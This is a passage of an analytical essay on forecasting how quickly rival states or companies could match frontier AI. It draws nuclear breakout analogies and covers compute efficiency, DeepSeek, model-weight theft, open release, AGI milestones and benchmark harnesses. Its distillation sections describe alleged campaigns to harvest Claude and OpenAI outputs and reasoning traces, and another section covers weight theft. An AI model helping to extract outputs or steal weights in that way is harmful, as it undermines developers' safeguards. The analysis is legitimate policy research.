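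The calculation assumes that a small developer benefits from new methods as much as a large one. Ho and colleagues similarly assume that efficiency improves at the same rate at every scale of training, because they lacked the data to test this. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses methods whose benefit grows with the size of the run, such as "mixture of experts", in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network. In his invented numbers, this design saves almost no compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. If many methods work like this, an analyst who applies the leader's rate of improvement to a rival with much smaller runs will overestimate how close the rival is.

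### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2026 Anthropic made a rare disclosure about how much capability it gets from its compute. Kaplan wrote that most of the year's Claude models took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train and that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capability. A Chinese account of the disclosure, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), includes his view that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research.

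Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that outsiders usually overestimate how much compute its models take. One careful outsider, the LessWrong user Vladimir_Nesov, explained in a reply to backslashN that he had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models used about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. He halved the figure after the disclosure. Such overestimates make a rival look further from matching the leader than it is, because the analyst thinks the rival needs more chips than it does.

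An analyst still couldn't apply Anthropic's conversion rate to other companies. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data. He also acknowledged that publishing the figure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. Chinese companies have the same reason not to publish theirs.

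Capability also depends on which stage of training gets the compute, so two developers could use the same number of operations and end up with quite different models. In the first stage, pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to good results. In the data Kaplan published, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, against 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model when it came out in February 2025, predicted text better than both but scored only 137.

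### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek is the best-known case of an analyst's conversion rate going out of date. In December 2024 the company released V3, an open-weight model that rivalled leading American chatbots. According to its technical report, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that came to $5.576 million.

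The number of operations follows from the design. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each weight the model uses. V3 is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

That is about a sixth of what Sastry and colleagues estimate for GPT-4. Even so, Epoch AI gives an updated V3 from March 2025 a score of 136.5 on its capability index, against 125.8 for the original GPT-4. An analyst in 2024 who assumed that a GPT-4-class model needed as much compute as GPT-4 would have expected DeepSeek's 2,048 chips to take most of a year, but they finished a better model in about 57 days.

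DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It made R1 by giving V3 more reinforcement learning, so that the model would write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. A later paper in *Nature* put the cost of the extra training at $294,000, about a twentieth of what V3's training cost. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch's index, and OpenAI's o1, released a month earlier, scored 142.3. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

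DeepSeek's report stated that the $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Many people nonetheless took it to be the whole price of catching up with American AI. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, partly because investors wondered whether anyone would still need so many chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, some of them weaker versions for the Chinese market. If that is right, V3's final run used less than 1 percent of the chip-hours available to the company in a year.

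The hours that DeepSeek reported are plausible, since they imply that the chips ran at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed, close to the 30 percent that Sastry and colleagues assume for GPT-4. Some people still decided that the reported figure had to be false, citing claims that DeepSeek had a large undisclosed stock of chips. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that it had about 50,000 H100s that it couldn't discuss because of export controls. Having that many chips would not prevent a company from training a model on 2,048 of them.

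That January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost, and that the saving was roughly in line with the existing trend. He supports export controls and competes with DeepSeek, so he had reasons to play down its achievement. But he put the trend at about fourfold a year, slower than the central estimate Ho and colleagues later published, so he probably wasn't overstating it.

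### Experiments and reasoning

A model's final training run uses only a minority of the compute behind it. Before a large run, researchers train many smaller models to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, most of it on research and development, and that the final runs of released models took only a minority of the research share. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes a sample disclosure form with illustrative figures, in which an AI company uses 64 percent of its compute for research on capabilities and 19 percent for serving customers. Real figures have begun to appear, including a snapshot in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* of how the company divides its compute.

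Experiments matter for a forecast because they are how a developer improves its conversion rate. In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, a simple model borrowed from Ryan Greenblatt makes the rate of software progress proportional to

$$L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

where L is research labour, human or AI, and K is the compute available for experiments. A company with as much labour as the leader but a tenth of the compute would progress at about 35 percent of the leader's speed. It would still do much better than a company with a tenth of both. The exponents are rough, but the formula explains why skilled researchers can make up for some missing chips without making chips irrelevant.

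A finished model also uses compute whenever it runs, and a reasoning model uses much more because it may write thousands of tokens before it answers. In AISI's tests, the same model completed more tasks when it had a larger token budget. Training compute alone therefore doesn't determine what a model can do. A rival might get a weaker model to match a stronger one on some tasks by letting it work for longer, though the rival could then run fewer copies. Reinforcement learning also uses compute to run the model, which has to generate many attempts for the training program to score.

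In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert observes that the best closed American models did not extend their lead over Chinese open-weight models, especially from the second half of 2025. He finds this surprising given the differences in compute for both training and research. If compute converted into capability at one fixed rate, the lead should have grown. Lambert credits the open-weight developers with abundant talent and enough compute to keep pace on established benchmarks.

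However, Lambert thinks Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores, and that closed models are more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. He still expects American companies to pull clearly ahead, partly because they can train on how customers use their products. Some of the Chinese developers' apparent efficiency with compute may therefore come from their focus on benchmarks. Some also comes from distillation, which Lambert considers helpful but not a complete solution.

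### AI that speeds up AI research

An AI model can help build the next model, whereas a stock of enriched uranium does not help anyone design a better centrifuge. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude cannot yet design and train its successor without people.

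Whether this feedback keeps accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Davidson describes a ratio, r, of the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency to the growth rate of research resources. Once AI does the research, better algorithms let the same chips do more of it. Progress then speeds up, even with no new chips, if r is above 1, because each gain in efficiency leads to a larger one. If r is below 1, the gains shrink and progress slows down.

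Measuring r is difficult because companies have been increasing their training compute while improving their methods. Suppose a company's new methods need 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that would have taken 10²⁶ with last year's methods, an apparent gain of 3.3-fold. If some of those methods work better in large runs, the gain might be only 2.5-fold in a run of 10²⁵ operations, the size used last year. Davidson made up these numbers too. He guesses that the bias is small in practice, and asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

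Estimates of how much AI has sped up AI research already differ. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration over the past year to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute that a company with more productive researchers would buy for their experiments. Outsiders can't easily check either figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

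Nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, perhaps because it got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistants with that speed-up because they were not good enough at the time.

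These explanations imply different forecasts. If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, a rival can get a similar boost by adopting the method, as DeepSeek did with R1. If AI assistance caused it, the company with the best internal model may keep pulling away, and last year's rate of algorithmic progress will underestimate next year's. Both probably contributed, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each did.

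An analyst could at least watch for a change in the speed of progress. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in speed within two or three months. It also raised false alarms in an average of 38 percent of simulations with no such change.

### Why compute still limits progress

Compute is still important. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data all need a great deal of it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Kaplan doubts, however, that one can infer much about a model from the size of a single training run.

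Even after efficiency gains, training a capable model takes a lot of compute. Vladimir_Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods developed since then could cut this to a third. On those figures, a rival with all of Anthropic's newest methods would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match a model that Anthropic has since surpassed.

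To gauge how much research depends on compute, Larsen and Dean estimate that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be delayed by about a year if companies limited capabilities research to 15 percent of their compute from January 2027. The estimate involves a lot of guesswork, but it suggests that an analyst should pay more attention to a rival's total research compute than to its largest training run.

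Compute also limits how widely a rival can use a finished model, as Moonshot found with Kimi K3. A model trained efficiently may still need a lot of compute to run, and a reasoning model that uses ten times as many tokens on each task can do only a tenth as many tasks on the same chips.

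## Model weights, distillation and open release

The fourth condition for a breakout estimate, that nobody can copy the product, holds for fissile material but not for AI. A trained model is a file that can be copied in full while the owner keeps the original, so a rival that lacks the compute to train a model may be able to copy one instead.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). At one byte per weight, the model would fill a large but manageable file of 2.8 terabytes, which would take about six hours to download at a gigabit a second. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 40 could hold the model with a little room to spare, or about 20 if each weight took half a byte.

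A state with 400 H100s could therefore run ten copies of a model that size. Training a model with 10²⁷ operations on the same chips would take almost 200 years.

### Designs, material and weights

A rival might seek a bomb design, the material for a bomb, or a model's weights. These differ in whether the rival can copy them and in what else it needs to use them.

| What the rival obtains | Can it make copies? | What it still needs |
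|---|---|---|
| Bomb design | Yes | Fissile material, and the work of building the bomb |
| Fissile material for one bomb | No | A design and every other component |
| Model weights | Yes | Chips to run the model |

Sastry and colleagues argue that the release of model weights has no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation. A bomb design also spreads easily, but on its own it does little damage to nuclear controls. Public weights would damage compute controls much more, because anyone with moderate expertise in machine learning could skip the training that the controls are meant to prevent. Sastry and colleagues conclude that developers need strong cybersecurity and that governments should have rules in place before dangerous weights become widely available.

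Wartime atomic espionage was more like stealing a company's training methods than stealing its model weights. Stolen methods would help a rival train a model but wouldn't spare it the training. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and Soviet designers modelled their first bomb closely on it. But they did not test it until August 1949, largely because they first had to build a reactor and make the plutonium. Historians usually estimate that Fuchs saved them a year or two. Another spy, Alan Nunn May, handed over some uranium, but far less than a gram.

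A stolen warhead is a closer parallel to stolen model weights, since the thief skips both the enrichment and the assembly. But the thief has only one warhead and can use it only once. The owner would probably notice it was missing, and it might have an electronic lock. Taking it apart could teach the thief a lot about bomb design, but a second bomb would still need its own fissile material. A thief could quickly copy model weights and pass them on to others, while the owner would still have the original.

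So the claim by Sastry and colleagues holds up, because weights are as easy to copy as a design and almost as ready to use as a warhead. They may have overstated how easily one person could run the largest of today's models, as few people own 40 H100s. But that person could rent the chips, or wait for a smaller model that performs as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less.

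### Theft

CNAS (2026) lists industrial espionage as one of three ways to catch up with the leading American developers, along with distillation and closing the gap in compute. Spies may try to steal methods or model weights. In 2024, for example, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres. A rival could use files like those to train its models more efficiently, but it would need the weights to avoid training altogether.

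How likely a theft of weights is depends on who is trying. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably keep out:

- **Level 1:** amateurs.
- **Level 2:** professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt.
- **Level 3:** criminal syndicates and insiders.
- **Level 4:** the standard operations of the most capable states.
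- **Level 5:** those states' top-priority operations, which might have budgets of up to $1 billion.

A forecast about China or the United States depends mostly on the last two levels. Nevo and colleagues expected that protecting weights against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, the standard it adopted did not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

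The best-known leaks of model weights came from people who already had access. In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. In January 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model. Analysts can't infer much from either case about how often a capable state could steal well-protected weights. A successful theft might also never become public, because the thief only copies the weights and the owner still has the originals.

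An analyst can include the theft of model weights in a forecast only as a probability. If the chance of a successful theft were 2 percent a month (an invented figure), the chance of one within a year would be about 22 percent, however many chips the rival had.

### Open release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any state, company or individual can download them immediately, and nobody can take them back. The breakout time for that model then falls to hours for any country with a few good servers.

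Most leading American companies keep their best models closed, while many leading Chinese developers release theirs. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), the technology specialist Alvin Graylin explains that this lets Chinese companies have developers around the world test and improve their models. Open release therefore mostly spreads capabilities from China to everyone else. It changes an American forecast about China only modestly, but it greatly changes a forecast about a country that could never train such a model itself.

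Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported a warning from Anthropic that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. But in October 2026, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Epoch still found that it could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

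Epoch also found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. If that continues, a country with no training compute will usually be four to seven months behind the best models on the market. To forecast when a small state could reach a given capability, an analyst should probably watch Chinese companies' release schedules more closely than the state's own data centres. Those companies could stop publishing their best models at any time, though, and the forecast would then have to allow the small state much longer.

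### What American companies and officials allege about distillation

Distillation copies a model's behaviour without needing its weights. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, defined it as prompting one AI model to generate outputs that can be used to train another. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes two common uses, both after pretraining. A developer may use the stronger model as a general source of training material, such as sample answers and judgements about which answers are better, or may try to transfer one skill, such as coding.

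Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distillation by competitors. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all decided that the Chinese companies they had caught distilling their models were breaking their terms of service, which Toner describes as a contractual violation.

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations of distillation. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven developers and had observed 151 million exchanges by operators affiliated with Alibaba between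 May and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the U.S. security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing has rejected such accusations as baseless.

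Some details in the agencies' advisory are inconsistent. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, many months after the original V3 and R1 came out. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly who copied what and when, though they do not show that the central accusation is false.

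### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's K3, launched in July 2026, rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on some benchmarks. A week later Michael Kratsios accused the company of large-scale, covert distillation from Fable 5. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called it a "heist". But Chow noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 incorporated anything from Fable 5, and that researchers disagreed about whether the timing made this possible.

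*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Other critics quoted in the article called the accusations political or reckless and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. Copyright matters to whether distillation is theft, but it doesn't affect a forecast, because the outputs are equally useful for training either way.

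Xian's reply is a good argument that Moonshot didn't build K3 from Fable 5. It is a weaker argument that Fable 5 contributed nothing, because distillation usually comes late in training and a company can do some of it in a couple of weeks. The reply also doesn't address earlier Claude models. Five months before, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distilling them.

More accusations followed in September. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim that Moonshot had used Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) mentioned one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, which is consistent with the claim. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* then described an attempt, first observed in early July, to extract the private reasoning its models produce before they answer. OpenAI found that the operators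 had not compromised a database. It linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

Moonshot seems likely to have distilled American models. Two competing companies independently reported it, though both would benefit from restrictions on Moonshot. It is still unclear whether Fable 5 in particular made much difference to K3.

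### How much distillation helps

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a developer gained from distillation. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot by September. If each contained 2,000 tokens of useful text, which is a guess, they would provide 46 billion tokens, about 0.3 percent of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3. Even if the exchanges were ten times as long, they could not replace pretraining.

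They could still matter a lot in the later stages, where a little extra training can have a large effect, as it did for DeepSeek's R1. The kind of data matters too. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security tasks, in which models trained on another model's exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries of it. That would explain why several of the alleged campaigns targeted reasoning.

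Distillation also requires compute. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, explains that the new model's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and on the compute available to train it. Anthropic uses this point to defend export controls. It argues that fast Chinese progress doesn't show the controls have failed, because much of that progress comes from American models, and copying them at scale requires advanced chips. Anthropic has long supported the controls, so it has an interest in this reading. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, gave more of the credit for Moonshot's K3 model to the company's talent, infrastructure and resources. But she also compared distillation to teaching students to pass tests, which can produce high scores without much understanding.

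The best evidence so far comes from the second half of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic made copying harder by strengthening their safeguards. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that this had slowed the company's work, and another source partly blamed it for the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to Constantin. Moonshot then began distilling models from Google and Meta. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that many other Chinese developers had also switched to Google's models.

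These reports rely on a few unnamed sources, and the new American rule on rented chips arrived at about the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Still, the companies would hardly have bothered to find substitutes if distillation were useless. They also kept working without it, and Z.ai released a stopgap model, GLM-5.4. Distillation probably speeds up Chinese developers meaningfully, but nobody has published a convincing estimate of how many months it saves.

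### How copying changes an estimate

Theft and open release remove the training-time calculation from the forecast altogether, whereas distillation only reduces the number of operations and experiments.

| Route | What drops out of the estimate | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | All of the training | The wait for a successful theft, and chips to run the model |
| Open release | All of the training | The wait for a developer to publish, and chips to run the model |
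| Distillation | Some experiments and part of the later training | Collecting the outputs, the rest of the training, and chips to run the model |

An analyst cannot estimate the waits in the first two rows by counting chips. A training-time estimate of five months therefore applies only to a rival that has to train the model itself. A rival that does not could have the model as early as next week.

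Distillation involves a delay, because a rival can only distil a model it can query. If a developer uses its best model only internally, outsiders cannot collect its outputs, although they might still steal its weights. A rival that depends on distillation will therefore tend to follow the leader's public releases, and may look closer to the leader than it would be on its own. This is the distinction tilmanr and Schaeffer draw between what China could sustain and what it derives from the United States. Forecasters should not simply extend the current trend to estimate how far China would get if American companies cut off access or stopped releasing better models.

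### What a copy leaves out

A stolen model is as good as the leader's on the day of the theft, but it falls behind as the leader develops better ones. The weights do not contain the training data, the code or the record of failed experiments, so a thief who wants next year's model has to steal that too or learn to train one.

But stolen weights would help with that. The thief could train the model further, use it to assist researchers, or distil it without limits, because no company could hide the model's reasoning or close the thief's account. If AI systems already do a substantial share of the work at leading developers, stealing one could speed up a rival's whole research programme. The rival would still need compute for its experiments, just as Moonshot depends on its overseas chips despite its alleged distillation.

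A copy of a model also doesn't come with the capacity to serve millions of people, which Moonshot lacked even for its own K3. Forty H100s might be enough for a spy agency that wants one copy to look for weaknesses in a few networks, but a government that wants AI to do the work of a million engineers needs far more. An analyst who learns that a rival has stolen a model should therefore count the rival's chips again, this time to estimate how many copies it can run.

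## What counts as reaching the milestone: a weapons test and gradual AI progress

The fifth condition for a breakout estimate is a fixed milestone, so a forecaster has to decide how powerful a model must be to count, whether a rival trains it or copies it. One way to check a proposed milestone is to ask whether two honest observers with the same evidence would agree on the date it was reached.

### Why a nuclear test suits forecasters

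The first Soviet nuclear test easily meets this standard. In the days and weeks after it, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. Some senior American officials still did not believe the test had happened, according to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, but further intelligence convinced them.

Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?*, defends the first test as the best sign that a state has gone nuclear. A successful test is usually public, and an explosion of several kilotons is hard to dispute. Tests are also hard to keep secret now, because monitoring stations can detect even a very small explosion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty uses the same marker, defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a device before 1967.

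Breakout estimates use a different milestone, the significant quantity of fissile material. A stock of uranium grows gradually, and the IAEA chose the amount that counts as significant. Hymans thinks this milestone is a worse marker than a test, mainly because outsiders often can't see when a state reaches it. In 1993 American intelligence judged that North Korea had enough plutonium for one or two bombs and probably had built them already. But documents that North Korea handed over in 2008 indicated that it had removed no plutonium from its reactor before 1992.

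Even a test can leave doubt. North Korea's first, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, by far the weakest first test in history. Hymans considered it a failure and still classed North Korea as a non-nuclear state. No minimum yield has been agreed, though yields below about 6 kilotons have tended to raise technical doubts. But people who disagreed about whether the device had worked could still agree on the date of the test.

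### India, South Africa and Israel

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called it peaceful. Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear* lists 1974 as the year India joined the states that had acquired and tested nuclear weapons. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, date India's arsenal to 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly. India first tested declared weapons in 1998. A forecast made in 1970 that India would have the bomb within ten years was therefore right only if the 1974 explosion counts.

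South Africa built weapons without a confirmed test. In 1977, before it had made any highly enriched uranium, Soviet and American officials discovered that it was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert and pressed it to stop. Jo and Gartzke date its first weapon to 1979. Hymans mentions a suspected explosion over the South Atlantic that year, which may have been a South African test. South Africa had dismantled all its weapons by July 1991, so an observer who waited for a confirmed test would have missed the entire arsenal.

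Israel has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons and has apparently never tested one. Jo and Gartzke date Israel's nuclear weapons to 1966, when it had the necessary components ready to assemble, but they note that the historian Avner Cohen puts its first device in 1967 and deployment in 1969. Hymans thinks Israel has had operational weapons since about 1973, or perhaps 1967.

Much of the disagreement about India and Israel comes from using different milestones. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) describe a continuum from having general technical ability, to being three to six months from a first device, to having finished weapons on missiles. They warn that well-informed assessors acting in good faith may use different criteria and get quite different answers.

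These cases weaken the fifth condition, but it still mostly holds. Of the ten states that Hymans counts as having acquired nuclear weapons, he thinks only Israel definitely committed itself to a sizable arsenal without testing. A forecaster who uses the first test as the milestone will therefore usually get a date that other people accept. AI has plenty of cases as awkward as India's, and it has no equivalent of a test to settle the other cases.

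### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. It is probably the best-known AI milestone and the hardest to put a date on. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026 that AGI had already been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said early the same year that it could arrive in five years (Todd, *Do we already have AGI?*).

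In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there". Around the same time, another OpenAI executive estimated that the company was 80 percent of the way to AGI and expected it to have an internal AGI system by the end of the year, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman defined AGI or gave a test for it, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

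There have been similar declarations about nuclear status. *The Puzzle of Nuclear Status* (2026) describes how Iran's president declared the country a "nuclear state" in 2010, after it had enriched uranium to 20 percent. Others could compare that claim, though, with an agreed idea of what a nuclear weapon is.

A more careful definition of AGI helps somewhat. Google DeepMind researchers proposed levels that compare AI with skilled humans. A "competent" AGI would outperform half of them across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" one would outperform 90 percent. Two observers could still choose different tasks or count different people as skilled. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten specific tasks and treated success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Observers could probably agree on when a model passed that test, but someone who replaced three of the tasks might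 conclude that the milestone was reached in a different year.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a strong financial reason to agree on what counts as AGI, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when OpenAI achieved it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces their attempts. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A later agreement reportedly defined it as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, which is easier to measure but not the same as intelligence. In October 2025 the companies decided that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later they made OpenAI's payments independent of its technical progress, which Willison takes to mean the clause is dead. If the two companies could not settle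 on a workable definition with so much money at stake, a forecaster should probably avoid the term.

### Named models and benchmark scores

Parity with a named model is a better milestone, because the model's weights stay the same as long as its developer keeps that version available. But observers still have to agree on what parity means. Kimi K3 rivalled Claude Fable 5 on some benchmarks, so one observer could reasonably date parity to K3's launch in July 2026, while another who cared about different tasks could say K3 never reached it.

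A single benchmark score may not settle whether an AI model has reached a milestone. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent.

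The gap comes from the harness, the software that controls which tools a model can use and what information it retains between steps. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The other harness preserves OpenAI's own record of the model's reasoning and compresses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported the effect of these changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

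If a forecaster had set the milestone at 80 percent without naming a harness, one observer would have said it was reached in September and another that it had not been reached yet. Naming the harness removes that dispute, so a benchmark score can pass the two-observer test. But it passes by measuring something narrow, and ARC Prize cautions that a full score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove a model to be AGI.

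### Dangerous capabilities and automated research

Governments care more about whether a rival's AI could do serious damage than about whether it can solve puzzles. Hacking is among the easier dangers to test, but the date an AI counts as reaching the milestone still depends on the benchmark. On its release, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, according to Willison. AISI's tests showed that the token budget matters too.

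Other dangers are much harder to test. Nobody can ethically check whether a model would let a novice make a biological weapon by having novices try. Developers therefore sometimes use a more cautious milestone, the point at which they can no longer rule the danger out. The IAEA defines the significant quantity in much the same way. Anthropic used this kind of milestone in May 2025, when it tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without deciding whether the model actually had the dangerous capability. The milestone is a sensible basis for precautions but a poor target for a forecast, because when it is reached depends partly on how thoroughly the developer has investigated the danger.

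Automated AI research might matter most, since a rival that achieved it could start to improve much faster, but it is a matter of degree. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research and development led by Claude rose by about 4 percentage points a month between February and August 2026, to 26 percent. If the share kept rising at that rate, which it may well not, Claude would lead half the work by early 2027 and 90 percent by about the end of that year. The milestones "AI does most of the research" and "AI does nearly all of it" would then be about ten months apart. Observers would also need to agree on what it means to lead a piece of research.

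### Legal compute thresholds

Legislators have chosen milestones that don't require judging a model's capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can change the figure. In the United States, a 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same figure to define a frontier model and counts the compute used for later fine-tuning.

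If two observers had a developer's full records and agreed on what to count, they could date when a model crossed a compute threshold to within a few days. Outsiders rarely have those records. A developer also chooses how much compute to use, so a model may never cross the threshold, as was the case for most of the Claude models released in 2026.

A bigger problem for forecasters is that a fixed amount of compute does not correspond to a fixed level of capability. DeepSeek's V3 was a better model than GPT-4, yet only GPT-4's training compute was above the EU's threshold. These thresholds may be useful for deciding whom to regulate, but a forecast of when a rival will cross one is a forecast of its spending rather than its capability.

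In their October 2025 terms, OpenAI and Microsoft also agreed limits on the compute of any models that Microsoft built towards AGI with OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared. The limits were significantly above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

### How far a small change moves the date

Suppose a rival's capability on some agreed scale is C₀ today and rises by g points a month. It will reach a threshold θ after

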